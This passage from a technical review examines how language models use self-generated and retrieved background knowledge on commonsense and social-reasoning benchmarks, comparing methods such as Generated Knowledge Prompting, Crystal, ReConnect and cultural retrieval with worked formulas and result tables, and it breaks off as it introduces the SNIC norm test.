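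Some of the clarifications for SocialIQA contained no background knowledge. In one scene, Austin fights for Quinn's life, but Quinn dies on the operating table. Asked why Austin did this, the model wrote that Austin wanted to keep Quinn alive, and the official answer is that Austin wanted to save Quinn. The model had answered the question in its own words, and the scoring model only had to find the option that resembled this answer. That may work better on a multiple-choice test, but it isn't the same as recalling a norm or a usual motive.

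For five of the tests, crowd workers also rated clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. They found only about 40% of the understandable ones helpful. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that an unhelpful clarification can still raise an option's score by adding related words.

### Generated Knowledge Prompting

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the fixed question openings with five hand-written examples, each pairing a question with a helpful statement. They showed GPT-3 these examples and had it write 20 statements for every new question. The example statements had to lead towards the answer without stating it. For a question about how many wings penguins have, "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird" was acceptable, but "Penguins have two wings" was not.

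A second model then answered the question once on its own (q₀) and once with each statement placed in front (q₁ to q₂₀). The final answer was

â = argmaxₐ maxₘ p(a | qₘ),

the option that reached the highest probability in any of the 21 versions. A single statement therefore decides the result, and a misleading one can win if it makes the model confident enough.

One CommonsenseQA question reads, "She was always helping at the senior center, it brought her what?" Without any added knowledge, the answering model gave "feel better" a probability of 0.97 and the official answer, "happiness", only 0.02. When it was given GPT-3's statement "People who help others are usually happier", the probability of "happiness" rose to 0.98. The statement is the kind of general truth about people that ATOMIC stores. But "feel better" was also a reasonable answer, and the statement contains the word "happier",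 so the model may only have matched the words.

The researchers also ran a random-knowledge control, using sentences that GPT-3 wrote without seeing the question. These are the scores on CommonsenseQA's development questions:

| Text placed before the question | T5, not fine-tuned | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 85.2% |
| Random sentences | 21.8% | 85.4% |
| GPT-3's statements | 47.3% | 85.3% |
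| GPT-3's own guesses at the answer | 51.8% | 84.9% |

Random sentences nearly halved T5's score and relevant ones raised it, so the content clearly mattered for T5. It made no difference for the fine-tuned model. GPT-3's guesses also helped T5 more than GPT-3's statements did, though the statements helped more on the study's three other tests. T5 is much smaller than GPT-3, so for T5 the knowledge came from outside. GPT-3 gained 9 points from its own statements on a test of everyday numbers, which is better evidence that a model can fail to use what it knows.

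### Crystal

Both methods use one fixed procedure to write statements and another to use them, so neither step can adapt to the other. *CRYSTAL* (Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) trained a single T5 model to do both. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate statements written by GPT-3 and to answer questions using those statements. In the second, it wrote its own statements and was trained to increase a numerical reward given for each one.

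Let m(k) be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the strongest wrong answer when it has statement k, and m(∅) the same margin with no statement. The reward is

r = ½ [tanh m(k) − tanh m(∅)],

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If a statement moves the margin from −1 to +1, a wrong answer becomes right and r is 0.76. If it moves the margin from 2 to 3, the answer was already right and r is only 0.02. So the reward mostly pays for fixing wrong answers and penalises breaking right ones. Rounds of training on the statements alternated with rounds of training on the answers.

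Crystal was trained on ten question sets, including SocialIQA. The comparison model was trained on the same sets but answered directly, without first writing out knowledge. On SocialIQA's development questions, Crystal scored 69.8% against the comparison model's 69.2% with 770 million parameters, 78.4% against 76.8% with 3 billion, and 82.2% against 78.5% with 11 billion. The gain at 11 billion is about 74 of the 1,954 questions, too many to be noise.

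The source of the gain is harder to identify. Imitating GPT-3 may have taught Crystal new things about people rather than helping it recall what it knew. Crystal also answers using several different statements and combines the answers, and combining several attempts often helps by itself.

Three experts looked at 100 of Crystal's statements from 25 tests. They judged that 34% substantially supported the chosen answer and another 19% merely paraphrased the question and answer. In one case, Crystal generated the correct statement that an anemometer measures wind speed and direction, then answered that it measures air pressure.

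### The introspection paradox

The knowledge a model writes can also mislead it. In one question, James knew he shouldn't have been buying beer for minors and didn't even get paid for it, and the model had to choose why this was bad. The options included "broken law" and "have no money". The model wrote, "James did not receive any payment for his work", and chose "have no money". Its statement repeats a detail from the question but leaves out the minors, who are the reason buying the beer was wrong.

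The example comes from Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Benefit from Knowledge Introspection in Commonsense Reasoning*. They tested five of Meta's Llama models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model answered directly in one condition, and in the other it first wrote background statements in the manner of Generated Knowledge Prompting. The table gives the direct score in per cent, with the change after introspection in brackets:

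| Benchmark | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.4 (+3.3) | 79.3 (+3.0) | 85.8 (+3.7) | 92.1 (−0.7) | 97.7 (−5.2) |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 53.6 (+4.3) | 62.0 (+4.0) | 74.0 (+2.9) | 78.6 (−0.1) | 92.8 (−3.2) |
| CommonsenseQA | 52.3 (+7.0) | 63.6 (+2.2) | 72.7 (+2.0) | 75.0 (−0.9) | 81.8 (−2.0) |
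| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (true or false) | 52.0 (+2.3) | 56.5 (+6.3) | 60.0 (+3.7) | 63.6 (+2.5) | 75.9 (+0.9) |
| OpenBookQA | 51.4 (+4.2) | 59.8 (+7.8) | 74.4 (−0.2) | 77.0 (−0.8) | 91.6 (−7.4) |
| PIQA | 60.7 (+0.1) | 77.2 (−0.9) | 79.4 (−1.2) | 80.5 (−4.9) | 89.3 (−3.1) |
| QASC (science, combining facts) | 43.4 (+5.4) | 60.6 (+3.2) | 71.6 (+1.4) | 80.1 (+0.4) | 90.1 (−7.3) |
| WinoGrande (who or what is meant) | 50.8 (+1.3) | 52.6 (+2.5) | 52.0 (+2.0) | 57.9 (+3.9) | 69.5 (+8.4) |
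| Average | 54.5 (+3.5) | 63.9 (+3.5) | 71.2 (+1.8) | 75.6 (−0.1) | 86.1 (−2.4) |

Llama-2-7b gained 3.48 points on average and improved on all eight benchmarks. Llama-3-70B lost 2.37 points on average and got worse on six of them, though it gained 8.44 on WinoGrande. Zhao and colleagues call this the introspection paradox, since one might expect a model with more knowledge to benefit more from writing it down.

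The formula for fixed and broken answers makes the result less surprising. Llama-3-70B started ARC-Easy with only 2.3% of its answers wrong, so introspection could fix very few. Its score fell 5.2 points, which means introspection must have broken between 5.3% and 7.7% of the right answers, depending on how many wrong ones it fixed. On WinoGrande, the model started with 30.5% of its answers wrong and gained 8.4 points, so introspection must have fixed at least 27% of the wrong answers.

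WinoGrande is the benchmark closest to social inference. One item describes Neil searching the neighbourhood for a missing dog until Samuel calls, and asks which of the two got the dog back. But the gain there may have little to do with the model's own knowledge, because almost any relevant text before the answer seems to have helped. In the same study, Llama-3-70B gained 6.0 points from chain-of-thought prompting, 8.0 from statements written by Crystal and 4.5 from statements written by Rainier, a model with only 770 million parameters.

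### Gain rate and risk rate

To explain the paradox, Zhao and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, grade every statement from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 0 to 2 for relevance. They called a statement harmful if both grades were below 2 and useful otherwise. They then defined

gain rate = P(wrong directly and right after introspection | useful statement),

risk rate = P(right directly and wrong after introspection | harmful statement).

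Across the five models, the gain rate was roughly 5% to 9% and tended to fall as models got stronger. The risk rate was roughly 10% to 22% and tended to rise. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger models gain less from useful statements and are more vulnerable to harmful ones.

The gain and risk rates resemble f and b but have different denominators. The fix rate f is a share of the model's wrong answers, and the break rate b is a share of its right ones. The gain rate is a share of all questions with a useful statement, including those the model had already answered correctly, and the risk rate is a share of all questions with a harmful statement. The gain and risk rates therefore depend on how often the model was right to begin with.

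Suppose that useful statements fix 20% of wrong answers and harmful ones break 20% of right answers, for weak and strong models alike, and that each model's accuracy is the same on both groups of questions. A model that starts at 54%, like Llama-2-7b, then has a gain rate of 0.46 × 0.20 = 9% and a risk rate of 0.54 × 0.20 = 11%. A model that starts at 86%, like Llama-3-70B, has a gain rate of 3% and a risk rate of 17%. The gain rate falls and the risk rate rises even though neither model is more easily misled than the other. So the measured trends show that strong models have more right answers to lose, but not that they are more likely to lose any given one.

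The labels are also generous, because a statement counts as useful if it is true or if the grader finds it relevant to the question.

### Where harmful statements come from

Zhao and colleagues used the model's attention weights to trace how strongly each word of a question influenced each word of the statement the model wrote about it. For harmful statements, the question's total influence was higher, especially in the middle layers, and a few pairs of words accounted for a larger share of it.

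One question describes a man whose fear of illness kept him from visiting certain friends. Llama-2-7b wrote that the man was afraid of hospitals, and the attention map shows that a few words of the question dominated the statement. The statement about James and his missing pay looks like the same mistake. A model that follows one striking phrase too closely tends to write about the phrase rather than the situation.

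This evidence is a correlation, however. Concentrated attention could cause bad statements, or hard questions could cause both.

### Discarding and rewriting statements

Their remedy has two stages and needs no training. The first discards doubtful statements. It estimates a statement's correctness from how uncertain the model was about each word as it wrote, and its relevance from the similarity between the model's internal representations of the statement and the question. The threshold depends on the model and the benchmark, so a strong model falls back on its direct answer more often on an easy test.

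The second stage rewrites what the first discarded, with the attention spread more evenly. Before softmax turns the attention scores into weights, the method divides them by

τ = 1 + α(1 − H / H_max),

where H is the entropy of the current weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, H_max is its largest possible value, and α is 1.7. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, which normally give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, H / H_max is 0.76, so τ is 1.41 and the weights become 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. The largest weight shrinks, and words that the model had nearly ignored count for more.

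The table shows average changes from the direct answer over the eight benchmarks, in points:

| Method | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | −3.2 | −2.9 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Self-Talk | −3.6 | −0.7 | −7.8 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| Generated Knowledge Prompting | +3.5 | +3.5 | +1.8 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
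| Statements from Crystal (11 billion) | +3.1 | +3.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −3.0 |
| Stage 1, discarding | +2.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Stages 1 and 2, with rewriting | +2.4 | +4.0 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +0.5 |

The full remedy is the only method here that helped all five models by more than about half a point, and it removed the loss for Llama-3-70B. But that model did equally well with plain chain-of-thought prompting, and the weakest model did better when it kept all its statements. Discarding statements also removed useful ones, and Llama-3-70B's gain on WinoGrande shrank from 8.4 points to 2.4.

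DeepSeek-V3's grades for harmful statements rose after rewriting, from 0.31 to 1.38 for correctness and from 0.63 to 1.24 for relevance. This is weaker support for the attention account than it appears, because Zhao and colleagues picked these statements for being bad, and a second attempt at anything unusually bad tends to be better. Statements that were already useful got slightly worse, which fits this explanation. A fair test would be to rewrite the harmful statements without changing the attention, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

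The eight benchmarks do not include SocialIQA, and all five models are much weaker than those of 2026. A strong model's baseline score is much lower on a hard social test than on school science, so the formula suggests that introspection could still help on the social test. However, a model can more easily write a plausible but wrong motive than a wrong fact about wind speed.

### Knowing a fact and applying it

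All this work assumes that models know more than they use. *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with knowledge about people. Its benchmark, CoCo, turns ATOMIC triples into 39,000 sets of multiple-choice questions. One question might ask how PersonX feels after playing football (tired), and another what someone who feels tired wants to do (take a rest). A third, which requires both facts in sequence, might ask what PersonX wants to do after feeling the effect of playing football.

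OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 79.8% of single-fact questions correctly. Even when it got all the underlying facts right, it missed the combined question 25% of the time, compared with 7% for people. It did best on questions about motives (xIntent), at 94%, and worst on questions about what happens to other people and what they want, at 71–72%. This weakness matters for social inference because many misjudgements about people concern bystanders rather than the person acting.

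KnowCoT, the researchers' own prompt, asks a model to name the core event, recall relevant knowledge and then work out the answer. It raised GPT-4o's score on combined questions with known facts from 75.1% to 80.4%, compared with 76.2% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. All seven models improved.

CoCo shares ATOMIC's weakness of listing several possibilities, any of which could be true. For the effect of playing football, the options include "get hurt", "feel happy" and "feel tired", so a model that picks "feel happy" may still know that football is tiring. CoCo also reports that only half of GPT-4o's right answers to combined questions came with all the underlying facts right, and treats this as a lack of consistency. But a model that gets 80% of single facts right would get three right only about half the time if its errors were independent.

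Yan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SocraticAgent*, measured the same gap on general questions. When asked about each needed fact separately, models explained it correctly 88–97% of the time on the first attempt. When two of these models answered the full question step by step, they wrote out only 58–64% of the needed facts. The researchers call this difference of about 30 points a recall gap.

That figure probably overstates the problem. A question that names a fact makes it easier for the model to recall, and a model can use a fact without including it in its written answer. Even with all the facts in the prompt, the models' answers included only 68–74% of them.

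Yan and colleagues' method has a model list the concepts a question involves, explain each one, criticise and revise the explanations, and then answer from them. Across three tests, it raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 65.9% to 76.8% and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75.1% to 78.5%. Supplying the reference facts raised Gemini to 88.9%, but those facts came from annotated references, and Yan and colleagues liken them to an answer key. The method lowered Gemini's score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, by almost 5 points.

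The results differ sharply from Zhao and colleagues' on CommonsenseQA, the one benchmark the two studies share. Llama-3-8B lost 0.9 points after introspection, while the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B rose from 72.4% to 81.1% with SocraticAgent. The rounds of criticism may explain some of this, since they let the model drop a bad statement before it answers. The baselines also differ, because Yan and colleagues' models wrote out their reasoning in both conditions.

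Questions that look simple can need many facts. In *Beyond Surface Simplicity*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted CommonsenseQA questions by how many pieces of knowledge the shortest correct reasoning contained. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 84.1% of the third needing the fewest pieces and 59.3% of the third needing the most. A single background statement probably won't help much with the harder questions.

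### Models that already reason before answering

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, have changed what introspection adds, because they may recall background knowledge without a special prompt. For factual questions, there is good evidence that reasoning helps them do this. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that models at the level of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 can access 10–20% of facts only by reasoning first, mainly because reasoning helps them find facts they already hold. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports gains for every model tested, with larger gains for less capable models, as Zhao and colleagues found for introspection.

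*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four reasoning models recalled answers to trivia questions better when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics, than with their default reasoning. The study also found that further training can improve recall. Trivia questions have one right answer, however, and recalling a capital city is a different task from recalling which of several motives fits a scene.

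Crystal (2023) seems to be the last published test of self-written knowledge on SocialIQA, a benchmark of social questions. The closest recent work studies reasoning as a whole. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 with non-reasoning ones on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Its cleanest comparison uses the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. But reasoning about a scene mixes recalled norms with deductions about who saw what, so the comparison can't show how much any recalled knowledge contributes.

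*Social-R1* (2026) trains a model with 8 billion parameters to interpret cues in a scene and identify people's goals in writing before it answers. Versions trained without some of the rewards draw conclusions from cues that the scene doesn't support, or misidentify a person's goal. When only the final answer is rewarded, the model picks the option whose words resemble the text. Crystal's reward also depends only on the answer, so part of its gain on SocialIQA could come from similar word matching.

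## Retrieving passages about everyday life and culture

A model that writes out its own background knowledge can only draw on what it learned in training, while retrieval adds text from outside the model. The systems in this section retrieve passages of ordinary text, from one sentence to a few paragraphs long, instead of the triples used by the graph systems described earlier. A passage can include circumstances and exceptions that a triple leaves out.

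### How the search works

Most systems follow four steps:

1. Their developers build a collection by splitting web pages, encyclopedia articles or lists of facts into passages.
2. A small language model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training has taught it to give similar vectors to texts that belong together.
3. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system scores every passage against it.
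4. The system puts the highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, into the model's input along with the question.

The score is usually the dot product of the two vectors:

sim(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ,

where q is the question's vector and d the passage's. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, the first high for text about elevators and the second high for text about crowding. (The numbers in real vectors have no such clear meanings.) The scene with Tracy and Austin in the elevator might become (3, 1). The passage "Elevators carry people between floors" might be (3, 0), which scores 9, and "People in a crowd cannot avoid touching" might be (0, 3), which scores 3. The passage about elevators ranks first, although the other one explains what happened.

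An older method, BM25, does without vectors. It ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

Retrieval can fail because the collection lacks the needed item, the search misses it, or the model misapplies it. If the collection holds the item for a share c of the questions, the search finds it in a share s of those cases, and the model then applies it correctly in a share u, the right passage leads to the answer for c × s × u of all questions. When each step works 80% of the time, that is only about 51%. For the other questions, the model relies on its stored knowledge, and the passages it received may mislead it.

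### Why common sense is hard to look up

Retrieval works very well when the searched text contains the answer. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, tested a small Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice questions about Latin American music, food, film and other culture. Each question came from one Spanish Wikipedia article, and the search collection held all 5,848 source articles. Retrieval raised accuracy from 60.2% to 93.4%.

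Common sense rarely meets these conditions. Few people write down that people in a full elevator can't avoid touching, so the collection may not contain that fact. The question also contains few useful search terms. In one item, the model has to predict what happens when a crumpled and a flat sheet of paper fall from the same height. The answer depends on air resistance, which the question doesn't mention, so a search on its wording tends to find passages about paper.

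Wikipedia helps less with everyday questions than with science. In *A Two-Stage Commonsense Reasoning Approach Based on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Li, Yuan and Che (2025) gave DeBERTa-v3-large text retrieved from 6.28 million Wikipedia articles. The model's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 83.0% on OpenBookQA's science questions, but only from 77.28% to 77.36% on CommonsenseQA's everyday questions, which is one more correct answer out of 1,241 questions.

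Two of their examples show that the passages corrected some answers and made others wrong. When asked for a facial sign of having fun, the model first chose "laughter". A retrieved passage about smiling as an expression of happiness led it to the official answer, "smiling". When asked what learning about science might lead to, the model first correctly chose "new ideas", but it switched to "atheism" after the search returned a sentence about scientific scepticism and "creation science".

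Even a passage that contains the fact can be hard to find if it states the fact indirectly. *ImpliRet* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tests search systems on simple questions such as "Who was in the UK?" whose answers are implied in computer-generated chats and forum posts, for example by a remark that Lenna was at Big Ben. Each question had one right document among 1,500. The best of six systems averaged 14.9 out of 100 on nDCG@10, which gives 100 when the right document comes first, 29 when it comes tenth and 0 when it ranks lower. The right document was therefore missing from the top ten for at least 48% of the questions. Motives and feelings are probably no easier to find, since people often show them without naming them.

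### RACo: a collection made for common sense

The first large attempt to build a collection for this purpose was RACo, which Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*, assembled from three kinds of source:

- 3.6 million facts that people had written, from Open Mind Common Sense, ATOMIC and Wiktionary;
- 2.9 million items from the training data of 19 commonsense benchmarks;
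- 14.6 million general statements filtered from the web.

The total is over 20 million "documents", but they average only 11 to 18 words, so most are single sentences.

Training the search was the harder problem. Developers can train a search engine for factual questions by treating any Wikipedia passage that contains the answer as a correct result. That doesn't work when the answer is "true", or when the useful passage shares no words with the answer. For question answering, Yu and colleagues instead used explanations that people had written, pairing "Where do people go to pray?" with "People go to a church to pray". For writing tasks, they used the reference answer itself, pairing the words "dance, kid, room" with "a group of kids are dancing around a living room".

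Training pulls each question towards its own passage and pushes it away from the passages that belong to other questions. A common formula for the quantity that training reduces is

L = −log [ e^sim(q, d⁺) / (e^sim(q, d⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, d⁻)) ],

where d⁺ is the right passage and each d⁻ a wrong one. If the right passage scores 2 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.67 and L is 0.41. Raising the right passage's score relative to the others lowers L.

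A version of the language model T5 then read the ten best passages and produced the answer. Yu and colleagues tested it on four kinds of task, using six datasets:

| Task | Dataset and measure | T5, no passages | BM25 search | RACo's trained search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an answer | CommonsenseQA, accuracy | 70.1 | 74.1 | 75.8 |
| Choosing an answer | OpenBookQA, accuracy | 66.0 | 67.8 | 71.3 |
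| Judging a claim true or false | CommonsenseQA 2.0, accuracy | 54.6 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| Judging a claim true or false | CREAK, accuracy | 77.3 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
| Writing a sentence from given words | CommonGen, SPICE | 31.6 | 33.2 | 33.9 |
| Explaining why a claim makes no sense | ComVE, BLEU-4 | 22.8 | 24.4 | 25.3 |

SPICE and BLEU-4 measure how closely generated text matches sentences people wrote. Retrieval helped on all six datasets, and on all but OpenBookQA, plain keyword search over the same collection produced more than half of the gain.

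On CommonsenseQA, the trained search placed the human-written explanation for a question among its top ten results 66% of the time, compared with 51% for BM25 and 6% for a search system trained only on Wikipedia questions. A trained search system therefore needed training specific to common sense.

A more varied collection also helped. With no passages, accuracy on CommonsenseQA 2.0's development questions was 53.8%. Any one of the collection's three parts raised it to about 57%, and all three together to 59.7%. Adding more passages per question was less useful. On CommonGen, the SPICE score rose at first and then fell as passages were added, which the researchers attributed to noise in the extra passages.

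Yu and colleagues didn't test unrelated passages, so their gains have the same weakness as many of the graph results. Some of the gains could also come from the benchmark items in the collection, because the search may sometimes return a training question that closely resembles the test question. None of the six datasets is specifically about people.

### Connecting passages that each hold part of the answer

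A larger collection can't solve the problem if nobody has written the needed sentence. Kim, Bak and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting the Knowledge Dots*, assume that the search will often return only indirectly useful passages, and have the model assemble the missing premise from several of them. Their system, ReConnect, searches RACo's collection together with explanations that language models wrote for other questions, 23.6 million passages in all. It works in five steps:

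1. The model writes several tentative explanations of the answer. For the falling paper, one of these brings in air resistance.
2. The system searches with these explanations as well as with the question. Kim and colleagues trained the search to place different explanations of the same question close together.
3. It draws three groups of five passages from the results. Each group starts with a random passage, and passages that resemble both the question and the group so far are more likely to join.
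4. The model extracts the useful content of each group as a short explanation.
5. It merges these explanations into one, then answers the question with that in its input.

The first step deals with questions that don't mention the knowledge needed to answer them. One question asks whether to make a hood for a cloak by sewing two pieces of fabric together or by draping fabric over one's head. Searching with the question alone returned "cloak is related to hood" and "Cloaks are made of materials". Searching with explanations returned a sentence about sewing a wash cloth onto a bath towel to make a hood.

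The last two steps connect the retrieved passages. For the question of how high a child can typically count on one hand, the passages were "A child can count", "kids can count on their fingers" and one about the thumb opposing four fingers. None contains the answer, but the model combined them and got five.

Kim and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 commonsense benchmarks. The collection included material based on the training questions for eight of these benchmarks, but not for the other eight.

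| Method | Eight benchmarks with related material | Eight benchmarks without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| One ordinary search | 75.6% | – |
| ZEBRA, the best earlier method | 78.4% | 75.5% |
| ReConnect | 80.4% | 80.1% |

One ordinary search added only 1.2 points, so most of ReConnect's gain comes from the steps it adds to the search. Its average on the first eight benchmarks fell to 77.2% without the tentative explanations as queries, and to 76.6% without the grouping and merging.

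Over 60% of the 8.5-point average gain on the other eight benchmarks comes from NumerSense, which asks for missing numbers, as in the counting question. Accuracy there rose from 36.5% to 79.5%. On the Story Cloze Test, which asks for the right ending to a short everyday story and is closer to social inference, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.2%. SocialIQA was not among the 16 benchmarks.

The passages' contribution is also unclear. ReConnect calls the model six times per question and writes about 560 tokens, whereas the plain model writes only its answer, so some of the gain may come from writing out reasoning before answering. Kim and colleagues don't report a version that writes and merges explanations without passages, which would separate the two effects.

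### A cultural knowledge base against web search

Many social norms differ between countries, so a model may need to look up those that were rare in its training data. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval from a purpose-built knowledge base with ordinary web search.

Their knowledge base combined four sources, about 468,000 entries in all:

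| Source | Content | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas | summaries of Wikipedia articles on cultures and norms | 239,376 |
| Cube | names of dishes, landmarks and art forms, with their country | 198,896 |
| CultureBank | descriptions of practices, from TikTok and Reddit | 22,990 |
| SeeGULL | stereotypes, labelled as such | 6,871 |

Only CultureBank, about 5% of the total, mainly describes what people do in particular situations. A typical Cube entry, for example, records that a plant belongs to Brazilian cuisine.

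For each question, the system retrieved five entries. In one version the model saw all five, and in a "selective" version it used only those it judged relevant. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the open model OLMo 2 7B. Only Gemini could also use web search, through a Google service that turns the prompt into a query and adds text from the results.

*Everyday knowledge.* The first test used about 34,000 questions from BLEnD about ten countries. Native speakers wrote BLEnD's questions, such as when people in a region usually have dinner, and answered them from their own experience without search engines (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026, *SemEval-2026 Task 7*). In the multiple-choice version, the options come from different countries.

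Web search helped Gemini significantly across the ten countries. On questions about Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3% alone, 62.9% with the best knowledge-base setting and 74.2% with web search. One question asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team and gave the options "coffee", LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. Gemini alone chose Real Madrid. With web search, it chose "coffee", which refers to the club Ethiopian Coffee.

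Some knowledge-base settings also got this right, although none of the entries they retrieved mentioned the club. One of them kept only an entry about Ethiopian sport in general. The researchers suggest that this entry led the model to rule out teams from other countries. When the wrong options are all foreign, a model can answer correctly this way, so a right answer doesn't prove that it found the fact.

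With the knowledge base, GPT-4o mini improved and slightly outscored Gemini with web search. At best, the knowledge base made no difference for OLMo. Averaged over the three models, the best knowledge-base setting scored 80.5%, which was not significantly better than no retrieval. Settings that passed all five entries to the model scored far lower on average than settings that filtered them.

*Norms.* The second test, NormAd, has about 2,600 short stories in which a character does something, such as greeting each guest individually at a party in Egypt. The model has to judge whether the action is acceptable in that country. When the prompt gave only the story and the country, web search again helped Gemini, and the selective knowledge base gave a significant gain across the three models. But entries often matched only the country or only the situation, and led the model to a wrong answer.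 When the prompt also stated the value to apply, GPT-4o mini did best with no retrieved text.

*Stereotypes.* About 4,600 questions described a person by one trait, such as "a fighter", and asked for the person's nationality. The only correct answer was that the model was unsure. Gemini did best without retrieval. With web search, it chose the stereotyped nationality much more often, by far the largest effect of web search in the study. Web pages repeat stereotypes, often as if they were facts. The knowledge base also contained thousands of stereotypes, but the three models on average avoided them slightly better with its best setting than without retrieval. Its entries begin "One stereotype of", which may have helped.

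*Human ratings.* The researchers then turned ten of the test questions into requests for stories, such as one about people of different ages eating together in Mexico. Ninety people, nine from each of the ten countries, rated how culturally informed Gemini's stories were from 0 to 4, without knowing which method produced each one. Neither method made a significant difference. The study was large enough to almost certainly detect a moderate effect.

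Some stories written with retrieval contained more local detail, but the story Gemini wrote about the Mexican dinner without retrieval already included *mole poblano* and a traditional supper gathering. With web search, Gemini sometimes summarised information on the topic instead of telling a story, and raters marked this down.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture differs from writing like someone who has lived in it, and that retrieval helped only with the facts. They tested three small models, with all prompts in English.

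Evidence from 2026 doesn't show that retrieval has closed the gap. In a competition on an extended version of BLEnD, Ousidhoum and colleagues found that the top-ranked entry averaged 59.5% on short-answer questions, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. GPT-4.1's scores ranged from 31% for questions in Moroccan Arabic to 85% for questions in English about Singapore. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes an entry that used retrieval and raised a passage's score by 30% if the passage mentioned the right region. The system's accuracy stayed low for Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese. The paper reports no score for the same model without retrieval, so the effect of the passages is unknown.

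### Sorting the failures

These failures call for different remedies, so it matters where each one occurred. The table assigns each to its most likely cause:

| Reported failure | Cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No entry on the Ethiopian Coffee club (Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues) | collection | no setting retrieved one, and the researchers found many such gaps |
| Low scores for Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues) | unclear, perhaps collection | the researchers mainly blame the scarcity of these languages in the model's training data, and then missing or mismatched documents |
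| No passage giving the number a child can count to on one hand (Kim and colleagues) | collection | the passages held only parts of the answer |
| Useless passages about cloaks (Kim and colleagues) | search | a better query found useful ones in the same collection |
| A third of explanations missing from the top ten (Yu and colleagues) | search | the explanations existed and served as the target |
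| Hidden facts not found (Taghavi and colleagues) | search | the right document was always there |
| Entries about the right country but the wrong situation (Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues) | search | related entries existed, though the exact norm may not have |
| "New ideas" changed to "atheism" (Li and colleagues) | model | it had the right answer before it saw the passages |
| Stereotyped nationalities after web search (Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues) | model | it treated a claim about a group as evidence about one person |
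| Summaries instead of stories (Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues) | model | the text it received changed how it read the request |

Collection failures and search failures are the hardest to tell apart, because a search that returns nothing useful looks the same whether or not the collection contains the item. To distinguish them, someone has to check the collection by hand or deliberately add the item, as Taghavi and colleagues did.

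The design also measures how well a model uses the documents, separately from how well the search finds them. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 93 out of 100 when it received only the right document, and 56 when it received that document among thirty similar ones. GPT-4.1's score fell from 88 to 23. The models could apply the hidden fact but often failed to find it among similar documents, so a longer list of passages is a poor substitute for a precise search.

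*Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) sorted errors by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question. Larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models often failed even with enough information. So for a strong model, the first things to improve for factual questions are the text collection and the search.

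The stereotype test is an exception. No passage could have supplied the person's nationality, so a larger collection or more accurate search would not have helped. The model needed to recognise that the retrieved text did not answer the question.

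## Giving a model the relevant social norm

In an oracle condition for social norms, the experimenter writes the right norm into the prompt, so any remaining errors can't come from a gap in the collection of norms or a failed search.

### One request, three prompts

Jordan is cooking and asks Taylor for "the mug". Taylor is standing next to one clean mug and two dirty ones. The request could mean any of the three, but most people would hand over the clean one. If Jordan were washing up, a dirty mug would make more sense.

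The scene comes from SNIC, the test in *Where Norms and References Collide*. The researchers wrote 120 such scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. The researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected got at least as many votes as any other. A program then generated 9,000 scenes from those 51 by changing objects and settings. The generated scenes cover seven norms and two conflicts between norms, with 1,000 for each.

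Every model answered under three conditions. For Jordan's request, they work like this:

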